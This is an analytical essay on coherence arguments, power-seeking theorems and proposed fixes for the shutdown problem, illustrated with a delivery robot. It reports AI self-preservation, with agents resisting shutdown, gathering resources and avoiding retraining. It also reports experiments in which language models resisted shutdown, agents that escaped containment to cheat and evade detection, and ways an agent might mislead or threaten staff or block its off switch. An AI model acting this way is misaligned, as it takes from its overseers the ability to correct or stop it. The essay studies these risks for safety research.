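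Sometimes the redescription is correct. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted a few days in Paris. She differs from a trader who keeps trading back to where he started if time and order actually affect her choices. With a machine, an engineer can often check this by offering the banana at three o'clock instead of one, or by reading the program to see whether it uses the clock.

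An observer can learn more from choices between lotteries. The expected-utility maximiser in the first section switches corridors when the chance of breaking the vase passes 40 per cent. An observer who knows its other utilities can infer from this that late delivery is worth 0.8 to it, and then predict its choice in any other gamble over the same four outcomes. Redescribing the outcomes can remove this predictive power too. If "nothing, after turning down a certain $2,400" counts as a different outcome from plain "nothing", some utility function fits the Allais choices.

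### Final states and simple functions

One way to rule out behaviour is to let utility depend only on the final state. Suppose each state is described by the robot's position, its heading and the location of the parcel. After 100 quarter turns, the faulty robot faces the way it did at the start, so it ends in the same state as if it had stood still. No utility function over these final states can rank turning above standing still.

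Such a function can still rank them equally. If it gives every state the same number, every policy is optimal, so the restriction rules out behaviour only when there is also evidence that the robot isn't indifferent. The level of detail in the state description matters too. If the state includes the battery's charge, turning leads to a flatter battery than standing still, and a function that favours flat batteries fits the faulty robot. But this function also predicts that the robot will take quicker ways of draining its battery, such as driving at full speed, so an engineer can test it and reject it if the robot doesn't.

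The restriction also excludes many sensible preferences, such as a preference for prompt over late delivery if the state doesn't include a clock. Shah argues that a function over snapshots of the world can't capture everything of interest, and that there is no reason to assume an AI system would have such a function.

A robot may act differently depending on whether its preferences concern the final state or its own actions. A robot with a rule against breaking vases itself may behave identically to one that ranks states with intact vases above states with broken ones, as long as both work alone. But if each can send out a second robot that lacks these safeguards, the robot with the rule can send it down the short corridor, because the second robot would be the one breaking the vase. The robot that ranks states has a reason not to. An observer who assumed that both have utilities over final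 states would be wrong about the robot with the rule.

Another possibility is to allow only simple utility functions. Shah expects a system that stores and maximises an explicit utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that fits in a program has to be fairly simple. Physical limits also exclude most policies. Three actions over 200 steps give about 10⁹⁵ possible sequences, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no robot can store a separate, arbitrary choice for each.

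But requiring a simple utility function doesn't exclude the faulty robot. Its policy is just "turn", and an almost equally short function fits it by giving one point per step until the robot does something else. That function is about the robot's own movements, so it predicts only what the policy already states. A simple function is more useful when it is about the world. For example, the three weights in the delivery robot's PDDL3 metric rank every plan in every building that the designers describe, including buildings where nobody has seen the robot work.

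### Systems that already have goals

According to one review of Shah's post, the people he criticises never meant to derive goals from the theorems, only to claim that expected-utility maximisation is the right mathematical model of an agent if it is goal-directed. This fits Omohundro's 2008 paper, which first defines an AI as a system with goals and then argues that it will adopt a utility function. The same review concedes that the claim about goal-directed agents has little content without restrictions on the utility function.

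Grace disagrees with Shah more directly. She accepts that no behaviour is impossible for a utility maximiser, but thinks what matters is how likely each behaviour is. She also points out that coherence depends on how behaviour fits with the preferences and beliefs inside the system, not on behaviour alone, so a system can look coherent to an observer and still have a reason to change.

Her example is Assistant-Bot, a program that buys a gym membership for its user. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to $7 a week to add morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week, a dollar more than at first, for a membership that excludes the classes and most of the day. Some utility function fits this sequence, for example one that assigns value to agreeing to things. But if Assistant-Bot's choices actually come from preferences for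 having a membership, having a better one and saving money, and it weighs these differently each time, then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to make the weights consistent.

Grace compares this to two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying a conversation. The other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but only the second is likely to drive off once the argument is over.

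In the terms of the first section, Grace has moved from as-if preferences to explicit or implicit ones, which makes her argument stronger. She expects systems that become more coherent to keep preferences close to those they started with. A creature that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on twelve, and is much less likely to come to prefer one particular sequence of red and blue balls. She also thinks coherence usually makes a system pursue its goals more effectively because consistency reduces waste, much as a company achieves more if it doesn't keep rotating between three chief executives with different plans.

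AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary written mainly by Grace, limits the claim to systems that already have some minimal goal-directedness. It also lists conditions a system must meet before it would correct itself: it must be able to detect the inconsistency, expect losses large enough to matter, treat those losses as a reason to become consistent, and be able to change its own preferences.

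The robot that kept booking corridors and lifts in a cycle meets none of these conditions. It has no code for comparing its preferences across all three routes or for rewriting its two-out-of-three rule. Any pressure to become coherent would have to come from its designers, who might notice the missing 30 pennies and decide the loss was too small to justify a repair. Grace accepts that nobody knows how strong the pressure is. It hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, although engineers may be able to change a machine much faster.

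Some critics think Grace is addressing the wrong problem. They argue that "maximises some utility function" is a poor definition of goal-directedness because it applies to everything, and that a better estimate of how coherent future systems will be doesn't supply a better one. Grace's hypotheses about red balls and chief executives rely on an intuitive sense of what pursuing a goal looks like. They are plausible for a system that starts out with money or clicks as a goal, but she offers them as guesses, without experiments.

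### Does training supply the missing premise?

The argument resumed in 2026 in the comments on Shah's post, where one participant objected that Shah ignores how AI systems are produced. The participant argued that almost any reinforcement-learning environment that grades later outcomes will give low scores to strategies that go in circles, and that natural selection has had the same effect on animals. A system could in theory have an overwhelming preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would eliminate that preference. The participant pointed to the attack on Hugging Face as a sign of what training produces instead.

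The respondent accepted this account of training but denied that it refutes Shah. Predicting that a capable system will gather resources takes two premises: that the system cares about outcomes, and that a highly competent system that cares about outcomes will gather resources as a means to them. Facts about training can support the first premise, but coherence alone can't, because an agent might competently satisfy a desire to act at random and never plan ahead. The respondent also expects powerful AI systems to care almost entirely about outcomes. The disagreement is about whether that expectation follows from a theorem or needs its own evidence.

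Others in the discussion thought the title of Shah's post was misleading, because maximising reward is enough to produce goal-directed behaviour and developers now train systems to do roughly that. A defender of the title answered that "coherent" normally means satisfying one's own preferences well, whatever they are about. If it instead means bringing about future outcomes effectively, goal-directedness does follow from coherence, but only because the definition already includes most of it.

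The reply is right about the logic, and the objection is probably right that a trained system is unlikely to resemble Shah's examples. But training removes only those preferences over histories that lower the reward, and the reward may itself depend on the history, as it does when the delivery robot loses a point for every step. A preference that doesn't lower the reward remains, so if turning left or right at the dock takes equally long, a robot that always turns left will keep doing so. The CoinRun agent's habit of running to the right survived training for the same reason. Knowing how developers trained a system therefore supports firm predictions about situations like those in training, and weaker ones elsewhere.

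### Where the utility model is useful

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, in which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed systems that are coherent only locally, also offers alternatives to the utility model. Expected utility theory doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable, so a robot that prefers broken vases to intact ones can satisfy it. To describe people, they suggest models that account for limited computation and for values that don't reduce to a single scale. For AI, they propose standards that fit a system's social role, such as assistant, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on. A delivery robot's role might require it to give way to staff and report anything it breaks. Such a standard is much more specific than "maximise utility", but it describes what the robot should do, and only tests can show whether the robot does it.

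For a resolution prover, the utility model predicts nothing beyond what the clause-selection rule already predicts. It is more useful for a trained prover such as NanoProof, because someone who knows the reward can expect shallow proofs if training worked. However, the reward can't be used to predict what the prover would do outside Lean.

A planner with only a goal formula is easier to predict from that formula and the order of its search than from a utility model. If the designers add costs or penalties and use a planner that guarantees the best plan, the utility model literally describes the program. An engineer can then read the weights and work out which plan the robot will follow in a new building, or how large a penalty would keep it out of the short corridor. The prediction fails if the planner's description of the building is wrong.

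A utility function fitted to a trained agent's choices has to predict choices that the observer didn't use to fit it. Brown and Young's scores for their maze agents passed this test. The rankings in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* predicted language models' stated preferences but not the quality of their work. A utility function that fits one kind of behaviour therefore needs a separate test before anyone uses it to predict another.

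## Which dangers depend on having a complete preference ordering?

Omohundro predicted in a 2008 paper that a system with almost any goal would gather resources, avoid shutdown and protect its goals from change, unless its designers took special precautions. These aims are instrumental subgoals, which a system pursues because they help with many different final goals. One of his examples is a chess robot that resists being unplugged because an unplugged robot can't win games.

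The argument applies to the delivery robot. A spare battery makes the parcel more likely to arrive. If someone switches the robot off in the storeroom or retrains it to collect cups, the parcel stays where it is. A robot that ranks D, L and V above N therefore has some reason to take the battery and to prevent both the shutdown and the retraining.

This reasoning uses only part of the robot's ranking. Suppose the robot leaves L and V unranked but prefers each of them to N. Both require a working robot, so it has the same reason to stay on. Completeness matters when designers want a robot that delivers parcels well and has no preference about its own shutdown.

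### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Alex Turner and colleagues formalised Omohundro's claim in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They assume an environment with finitely many states, rewards that depend only on the state, and an agent that always knows which state it is in and follows an optimal policy. Roughly, they prove that if one action leaves the agent with copies of all the options another would leave, plus others, then most reward functions favour the first action. Shutdown usually leaves very few options, since an agent that is off can only stay off.

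Suppose the delivery robot can either let someone switch it off for good or go to one of three rooms and stay there. If it maximises its long-run average reward, only the reward of its final state matters. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways, each giving a different reward function. "Off" gets the highest reward in 6 of these functions and a room gets it in the other 18, so three quarters favour staying on. This proportion depends only on the number of each kind of state, so with one room and three separate "off" states, three quarters would favour shutdown.

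Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extend this method to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider every reward function that would have produced the right behaviour in training. These functions can assign any rewards to states the agent never visited. In a new state, the agent might have one action that shuts it down and others that lead to n unfamiliar states it can keep returning to. If the agent cares enough about the future, any function that favours shutdown can be turned into one that favours staying on by swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of those n states. There are n such swaps, so n/(n + 1) of the functions favour avoiding shutdown, which is 99 per cent when n is 99.

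That share is a probability only if training is equally likely to produce each function. Thorstad (2026) rejects this assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A system that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino one, although some reward function that fits its training would favour the theft. Training can instil the wrong aim, as it did in the CoinRun agent, but that agent kept running to the right and didn't pick a new aim at random. The theorems show that many goals favour staying on, but they don't show how likely training is to produce one of them.

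Other goals give no such incentive. An agent that gets the same reward everywhere is indifferent to shutdown, and the utility function of the robot that turns on the spot gave it no reason to recharge. Thorstad points out that an agent can also have several goals. If one is to respect what people want, staying on against their wishes serves some goals but harms that one. If staying on would lead to a catastrophe, it would also defeat many goals it would otherwise serve.

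### Paying to stay on

Suppose the robot cares only about the number of parcels it delivers. Staff plan to switch it off after an hour. The robot can allow this, or spend the first hour disabling the switch instead of delivering a parcel. The numbers come from a paperclip example in Thornley's (2025) *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*.

| Action | Shutdown after one hour | Shutdown after two hours | Average number of parcels |
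|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 parcel (90% chance) | 3 parcels (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 parcels (10% chance) | 2 parcels (90% chance) | 1.8 |

Resisting costs a parcel in either case, but it makes the longer run much more likely. A robot that maximises the average resists.

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves three theorems about when agents behave like this. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause a press. According to the First Theorem, an agent that prefers what it expects if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent a press, and one with the opposite preference will try to cause it. The agent has to meet six conditions:

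- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It prefers a higher chance of whatever it prefers.
- Moving probability between equally good results makes no difference to it.
- It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

In the theorem's setting, the agent's three actions affect only the chance that the button is pressed. The theorem doesn't require complete preferences, so gaps elsewhere in an agent's preferences don't stop it from interfering with the button.

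The Second Theorem assumes completeness, transitivity and independence from other options. An agent that meets these conditions has no gaps in its preferences, so it can be neutral about shutdown only when there is an exact tie, which any small improvement breaks. Thornley's example is an agent that discovers facts, but the same reasoning applies to a robot that delivers 0 to 5 parcels in a run of one or two hours and prefers more parcels among runs of the same length. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run are ties, and the robot has a preference in at least 30.

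The Third Theorem adds two conditions to the three assumptions: the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when it is shut down, and it is patient, meaning it will accept less now for enough more later. In some cases, such an agent will give up some of what it could achieve now to prevent or cause a later shutdown. Suppose the robot would rather deliver 101 parcels tomorrow than 50 today, and is indifferent between shutting down tonight and spending tomorrow idle. By transitivity, it prefers delivering none today and 101 tomorrow to delivering 50 today and then shutting down. It would therefore give up 50 deliveries to prevent the button from being pressed, and a more patient robot would give up more.

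An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of these conditions. Designers could train it to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts that this would be reliable. The agent could also hide its behaviour, mislead or threaten people, build a decoy button or get another machine to help. Training against each method might teach it to avoid only those particular methods, or give it an aversion too weak to outweigh an unusually good opportunity.

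### When a request is information

Thorstad replies that the First Theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to shut down. A request changes what the agent believes. Suppose the robot expects to deliver two more parcels if it continues, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident as bad as losing 1,000 parcels. Continuing is worth 2 − 0.1 = 1.9 parcels. Then a technician urgently asks it to stop, and the robot raises its estimate of the chance of an accident to 1 in 100. Continuing is now worth 2 − 10 = −8 parcels, so the robot prefers to shut down.

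This robot has a complete preference ordering and maximises expected utility, so a complete ordering isn't enough to produce resistance. But the reply works only if the robot cares about accidents and trusts the technician, and Thornley wants a safeguard for systems that may not care what people want. Thorstad notes that his dog often disobeys him but won't eat him, and thinks imperfect obedience is a long way from causing a catastrophe after an explicit warning.

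Tests on language models haven't settled the matter. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger their shutdown. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown 88 to 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction overrode all others reduced its rate to 2 per cent. Google DeepMind researchers then eliminated resistance in three models by telling them exactly how to shut down.

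Some of the resistance therefore came from unclear instructions. None of it required a complete preference ordering, because a model that favours finishing its task would behave the same way.

### Making the agent indifferent

An older proposal, Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference, keeps the complete ordering and changes the utilities. Nate Soares and colleagues examined it in 2015. The agent has its normal utility if nobody presses the button. If someone does, it has a utility for shutting down, plus a correction that makes the two cases equally good in expectation. Suppose the robot expects to deliver 5 parcels if it keeps working and gets 0 for shutting down. The correction is then 5, so the robot has no reason to block the button or to press it.

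With the correction, the expected utility of any action is

EU(action) = E[normal utility | action, no press].

The agent therefore acts as if nobody will ever press the button. If the wire to the button frays, the robot won't spend even a second repairing it. It will also spend all morning preparing for the afternoon's deliveries even when shutdown at noon is almost certain. Thornley mentions both flaws.

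Soares and colleagues also found that such agents try to "manage the news". Suppose the lift is equally likely to be working, which allows 10 deliveries, or broken, which allows none. The robot's expected utility is 5. If it can arrange for someone to press the button whenever the lift is broken, it delivers 10 parcels whenever nobody presses the button, and the correction raises its utility to 10 when someone does. Its expected utility doubles, although it delivers no more parcels.

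### No preference about when to stop

Thornley's own proposal deliberately uses incomplete preferences. He would train agents to have ordinary preferences between trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths, where length is the number of steps before shutdown. He calls this POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". The robot would prefer three parcels in two hours to two parcels in two hours, but it would have no preference between either of these and one parcel in one hour. It would still have no preference if the two-hour run produced a thousand parcels.

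POST allows almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length, so it is meant to work even if the designers fail to give the agent good aims. Thornley also argues that POST is easier to train than a general aversion to resisting shutdown, which depends on complicated human judgements about what counts as resistance.

Thornley defines preferences by behaviour, so that an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. A robot with no preference between stopping after one hour and stopping after two would therefore sometimes pick two, which seems to be a problem. But Thornley argues that a competent agent never rules out any length completely. It gives some small probability to an early shutdown even if it resists, and to a late one even if it allows shutdown. Each option is then a gamble over the same lengths, and POST alone doesn't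 determine the choice.

A further condition for these gambles is that an agent with no preference between several results won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. In Thornley's example, an ice cream shop spins a wheel to pick your free flavour. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel.

Together with a version of POST for gambles, this condition implies what Thornley calls Neutrality. A neutral agent chooses one option over another if it is at least as good for every possible run length and better for at least one, regardless of how either option affects the probability of each length. In the table, allowing shutdown gives 1 parcel in a one-hour run and 3 in a two-hour run, while resisting gives 0 and 2. The neutral robot therefore allows shutdown, although resisting would give it more parcels on average.

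Neutrality doesn't settle cases in which each option is better for a different length. Suppose the robot can deliver one parcel in the first hour and none in the second, or load a trolley first and deliver three in the second. Delivering now is better if shutdown comes after one hour, and loading is better if it comes after two. With further conditions, including the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms within each length, Thornley derives a rule he calls Neutrality+. Under this rule, the agent adds up each option's expected utilities across the lengths, ignoring how likely each length is. Delivering now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and loading scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the robot loads the trolley. Designers can give some lengths more weight than others, but the agent's actions never change the weights.

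This rule ranks every pair of gambles over the same lengths. If Thornley is right that deployed agents face only such gambles, an agent with POST has complete preferences over all the options it meets in deployment. Its lack of preferences between different lengths matters in training, where it learns to ignore how likely each length is. The deployed agent still isn't an expected-utility maximiser, because it violates the independence axiom.

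### Where neutrality fails

A neutral robot can be reckless. Suppose it can drive carefully and deliver one parcel in the first hour, or speed and deliver two. If staff don't switch it off after that hour, it will deliver 100 more in the second. They are 99 per cent likely to switch it off if it speeds and 1 per cent likely if it drives carefully. Careful driving therefore delivers 100 parcels on average, and speeding delivers 3. The neutral robot still speeds, because speeding delivers one more parcel whether the robot runs for one hour or two. Thornley accepts this as a drawback but answers that staff can still switch the robot off and retrain it to avoid speeding.

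Also, neutrality keeps the robot from resisting shutdown only if resisting has some drawback for the robot. It usually does, because it takes time away from deliveries. But the robot might park its trolley in front of the switch just because that is the most convenient place. Thornley recommends having several independent ways to shut the agent down, so that it is unlikely to block them all by accident.

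Neutral agents can manage the news too. Before the robot knows whether the lift works, it might build a helper that blocks the switch only if the lift is working. This would raise the average number of parcels in the longer runs, because a larger share of those runs would have a working lift. Thornley predicts that in future systems the effort of building the helper would outweigh the gain in most cases, and that the helper requiring the least effort would usually be easy for people to notice.

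### Training agents to be neutral

To train POST, designers give the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length and keep it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. Suppose the robot makes two runs, each scored up to 1 point against the best run of that length, and the second score is halved if both runs have the same length. A robot that always picks the long run scores at most 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If it chooses the length by coin toss, it repeats itself half the time and can average 1.75. Alternating could score 2, but the robot can't do this reliably because it doesn't know what it picked before.

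Thornley and colleagues tested this kind of reward on simple agents in 2025, and Carissa Cullen and colleagues used it to train deep reinforcement-learning agents in 2026. In their experiments, an agent moves around a small grid, collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues use two scores:

Neutrality = −Σ P(l)·log₂P(l)

Usefulness = Σ P(l)·(coins collected at length l / most coins possible at length l)

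where P(l) is the probability that the agent's run has length l, and both coin counts are expected values. With two lengths, an even split gives the maximum Neutrality of 1, a 90–10 split gives 0.47, and always choosing the same length gives 0. The trained agents came close to the best possible results on both scores.

Thorstad objects that Usefulness does not count the coins an agent gives up by taking short runs. Suppose the best short run collects 1 coin and the best long run collects 10. An agent that always takes the long run averages 10 coins, while a neutral agent, which splits evenly between the two, averages 5.5. Both have a Usefulness of 1. If the long run collected 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5, and its shortfall grows without limit as the long run's coins increase. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness.

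The objection correctly describes the drawback of this safeguard, and designers will accept that drawback only if they expect other safeguards to fail. The scores also measure random choice between lengths, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the agent would refuse to give anything up for a longer run when the length is uncertain. Thornley's argument depends on that refusal.

### Choices that a complete ordering forces

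A complete ordering can do harm even if the agent never resists shutdown, because it commits the agent to comparisons that its designers may have no good way to make. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), Eckersley argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as medical decision support and autonomous weapons, shouldn't have a single utility function. He relies on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, which show that no complete and transitive ranking of populations satisfies several widely shared moral judgements at once.

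One of these theorems can be illustrated with invented welfare scores, where anything above 0 is a life worth living:

1. Start with a population in which everyone has an excellent life, at 100.
2. Raise them all to 101 and add a huge number of people at 1. Making everyone better off and adding lives worth living doesn't make things worse.
3. Put everyone at 2 instead. If the added group is large enough, this equal population is at least as good as the unequal one.
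4. Raise everyone from 2 to 3. This is better.

By transitivity, the last population is better than the first. But lives at 3 are still barely worth living, and many people judge that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives at that level. The judgements therefore form a cycle.

Eckersley suggests leaving some of these comparisons open. He proves that at least two in any such cycle must stay open, because transitivity would settle a single open comparison from the others. The alternative is to accept a conclusion that most people find unacceptable, as some philosophers do. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one of these conclusions into a machine while people still disagree about them. Learning the utility function from human judgements doesn't help if it still produces a complete ordering.

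An incomplete ordering doesn't specify what the system should do when it can't rank its options. It could ask a person, do nothing, choose at random or look for a better option, but Eckersley considers none of these ideal. For the delivery robot, doing nothing leads to N, which is worse than both of the outcomes it can't compare.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, find a related problem in how developers train language models. Developers usually ask people to pick the better of two answers. Someone who can't compare the answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and a system that assumes complete preferences will model her as irrational. A system that is too certain about what she wants, and treats her choices as mistakes, has less reason to defer to her when she tries to shut it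 down. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want systems to allow for incomparable options and to represent their own uncertainty about what people want.

Their solution to the shutdown problem also gives up continuity. If the penalty for evading a shutdown instruction were finite, enough extra parcels would make disobedience worthwhile. They therefore use a strict priority order, or lexicographic utility, which compares the number of parcels only when two options are equally obedient. Such utilities are called non-Archimedean because some differences are infinitely larger than others. The value of shutting down must also depend on whether the robot was told to, since a fixed bonus for shutdown could make it stop when nobody had asked.

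A lexicographic ordering can be complete, so this safeguard doesn't depend on gaps in the robot's preferences. Its weakness is that the robot has to recognise every form of evasion. Thornley raised the same difficulty about training an aversion to tampering, and Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that preferences which depend on the instruction are hard to learn from examples. If the robot is never certain that an action counts as obedient, a strict priority on obedience could also make it give up every delivery to reduce a tiny risk of disobedience, like the robot that accepted no risk to the vase.

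### What a gap protects

A gap in a robot's preferences removes its incentive to resist retraining only when the retraining concerns the options it leaves unranked. Suppose engineers want to retrain the robot to choose V over L. A robot that ranks L above V has a reason to resist, because its later choices would be worse by its present standards, but a robot that leaves the two unranked does not. If the engineers instead want to retrain the robot to collect cups, the parcel would stay in the storeroom. Both robots have a reason to resist that change, because both prefer any delivery to none.

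To gather resources or avoid shutdown, an agent likewise needs only to prefer some outcome that is easier to reach with more resources or more time. Giving the robot incomplete preferences about vases and delays wouldn't prevent either behaviour. Completeness matters more for the time of shutdown, because a useful agent with complete preferences will nearly always prefer one shutdown time to another. POST removes that preference, but a robot that is neutral about timing could still take another machine's battery if that helped it deliver more parcels before shutdown.

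The harm that concerns Eckersley does depend on completeness. A medical system that ranks every pair of outcomes has an answer to every conflict between patients, even when no answer is justified. It can act on that answer even if it does not seek resources and shuts down whenever asked.

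## Are symbolic planners and theorem provers safer than trained agents?

A planner with only a goal formula, or a prover with only a conjecture, doesn't rank every pair of outcomes, so it avoids the forced comparisons that worry Eckersley. Engineers can also control it by reading and correcting its objective before it runs, which doesn't work on a trained agent. The delivery robot's goal is one line in a problem file, and anyone who notices that the vase is missing can add it. A reward function is just as readable, but reading it wouldn't have revealed that the CoinRun agent had learned to run to the right.

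The planner can use only the actions that its designers describe. If those actions are driving to a room and carrying the parcel down either corridor, no plan can include disabling a switch or copying a file. The planner also stops when it finds a plan, runs out of possibilities or reaches its time limit. A trained agent with a web browser and a command line can do anything those tools allow, and it may keep running until someone stops it.

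### How a program with no preferences does harm

If a planner's only goal is to get a parcel to the office, it may, without any malfunction, send the robot down a short corridor where the robot breaks a vase. Requiring the plan to keep the vase intact would prevent this, but the next plan may cause another harm that the goal doesn't rule out, such as blocking a fire door.

A proof has the same limit. Suppose a prover shows that the long corridor is safe for the vase, using an axiom that the vase stands in the short one. If a cleaner moves the vase, the proof is still valid, but the robot may break the vase.

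The fixed list of actions protects people only while it stays short. Suppose the designers let the robot lock doors, and their model includes a technician who will enter the storeroom and switch the robot off unless it locks the door. Every successful plan now includes locking out the technician. The planner will return such a plan even though it ranks outcomes only as pass or fail. The planner won't resist if someone stops its search, but a robot following the plan will resist shutdown.

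Plans can also do harm through the people who carry them out. In the discussion of Shah's work, one participant argued that a person who blindly follows a plan she can't understand is an extension of the AI, and that if she can understand and approve the plan, she might as well let the machine carry it out. Shah's counterexample was Google Maps, which plans routes for people without trying to gather resources. The participant replied that Google Maps works inside a map that people gave it, and that a system able to build its own detailed model of the world would find that resources are useful for almost anything. Such a system would try to get resources only if it also had a goal they served and a way to obtain them. But in a plan with thousands of steps, people might not notice the ones that gather resources.

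A prover can also become part of a goal-directed system, depending on what someone asks it. If a user asks which action maximises some function, and a robot carries out the answer, the combined system behaves like a maximiser.

Trained agents have failed in ways that are harder to trace to a missing line in a file. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified.

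| | Symbolic planner | Theorem prover | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the objective? | In the goal formula and any costs or penalties | In the conjecture and axioms | In the reward function during training; any learned aim is in the parameters |
| Can people inspect it? | Yes, though they may miss an omission | Yes, though long formal statements are hard to check | They can read the reward, but must infer the learned aim from tests or internal activity |
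| When does it stop? | When it finds a plan, exhausts the options or reaches a limit | When it finds a proof, exhausts the clauses or reaches a limit | When the task ends or someone stops it; some agents can choose to continue |
| What happens outside its model? | It plans as if the model were correct | Its theorems may be false of the real world | It still acts, sometimes skilfully and for the wrong aim |
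| Does it have a reason to resist shutdown? | Not during the search, but its plan may include resistance if the model covers shutdown and a way to prevent it | No, because it can only make inferences | Yes, if it prefers outcomes that require it to keep running |
| How does it typically fail? | The goal leaves something out | It proves the wrong statement, or relies on a false axiom | It learns the wrong aim or exploits the scorer |

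A system such as AlphaProof belongs in two columns, because a trained network proposes its steps and a symbolic program checks them.

### The machine that had to settle the Riemann hypothesis

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine that is assigned to settle the Riemann hypothesis and takes over the Earth's resources to build computers for the job. People often cite the story as a warning that even a purely mathematical goal can be dangerous. Whether the warning applies to a theorem prover depends on how the prover chooses its actions.

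A resolution prover has no model of the world that includes computers, no way to obtain them, and no rule for choosing whatever makes a proof more likely, all of which Minsky's machine needs.

A planner could have the first two if its designers supplied them. Suppose one computer gives a 50 per cent chance of finding a proof, and each extra computer halves the chance of failure. Two computers give 75 per cent, three 87.5 and ten 99.9. A machine that maximises the chance of a proof always gains from one more computer, while a planner that only has to reach 95 per cent can stop at five. But a plan to seize a million computers also meets the 95 per cent target, and the planner may return that plan if it finds it first.

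Minsky's machine is therefore an open-ended agent with a mathematical goal, not a program that only searches for derivations. Claude, which helped Alpöge find the real proof, falls somewhere between the two. A general-purpose model that can write and run programs has some of the abilities Minsky's machine would need, so its safety depends on its training and what it can access.

### Can a game-playing search affect its host computer?

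A participant in the discussion under Shah's post on coherence arguments observed that chess and Go programs had become superhuman without trying to shut down other programs on the same computer. Another described how a game-tree search with a learned component could come to do so:

1. The search stores the positions it examines, so a very wide search can use up the computer's memory.
2. The operating system then shuts down a program to free some memory, and it may pick one other than the search.
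3. The search can now examine more positions, so it plays better for the rest of the game.
4. Training reinforces the habit of searching widely at the start.

The program never represents the other programs or acts on them directly. The participant compared this to an evolutionary experiment with noughts and crosses, in which one program learned to make the board so large that its competitors crashed.

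The scenario depends on details such as whether the search has a memory limit, which program the operating system shuts down, and whether the learned component controls the shape of the search or only scores positions. The participant conceded that if it only scores positions, the benefit might look like noise and never be reinforced. Sceptics replied that a programmer could cap the memory, and that reading the source code would help more than theorems about utility maximisers. Others worried that people might call a program safe because their description of it leaves out the computer it runs on.

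The mechanism is hypothetical and requires learning. A search with fixed rules might crash another program by accident, but it wouldn't get better at doing so.

### Useful systems without an overall goal

Shah argued that since competence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour, researchers should look for capable systems that don't optimise a single function over the long term. He suggested that it might not make sense to ask what happens if such a system's utility function is slightly wrong. He didn't claim to know how to build one. He expected economic pressure to produce goal-directed systems by default, so an alternative would have to be useful enough to compete.

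Commenters suggested a question-answering system that searches its knowledge for a fixed number of steps and never models the effects of its own answer, so it can't plan to manipulate the reader. They also suggested a model of the world that people could browse like an encyclopedia. Critics doubted that people could do a large share of the planning and still compete with a fully autonomous system. Shah later said that ordinary deep reinforcement learning seemed more likely to produce advanced AI than he had thought, so he expected powerful systems to be goal-directed.

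Eric Drexler proposed in 2019 that advanced AI could consist of many services, each with a bounded task, budget and deadline. For a delivery, one service could map the building, another could propose routes and a third could look for hazards. Each would stop after producing its result, and none would try to maximise deliveries over the coming year. Critics reply that a single agent may work better because developers can train it as a whole and it doesn't have to wait for people between steps. They also warn that a network of services could behave like an agent even if no single service does.

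The industry has mostly moved the other way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes leading companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents, and the failures Bengio described in 2026 came from agents. But Drexler's division of labour has influenced safety research. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) credits his 2023 Open Agency Model with separating the work of specifying a task, solving it and checking the solution.

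### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, and their approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails to.

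For the delivery robot, the model could give probabilities for where people and vases are, and the specification could limit the chance of a breakage to 1 per cent. The robot would move only after the verifier had confirmed that its route met that limit. An uninterpretable neural network could propose the route, since the guarantee applies to the route itself.

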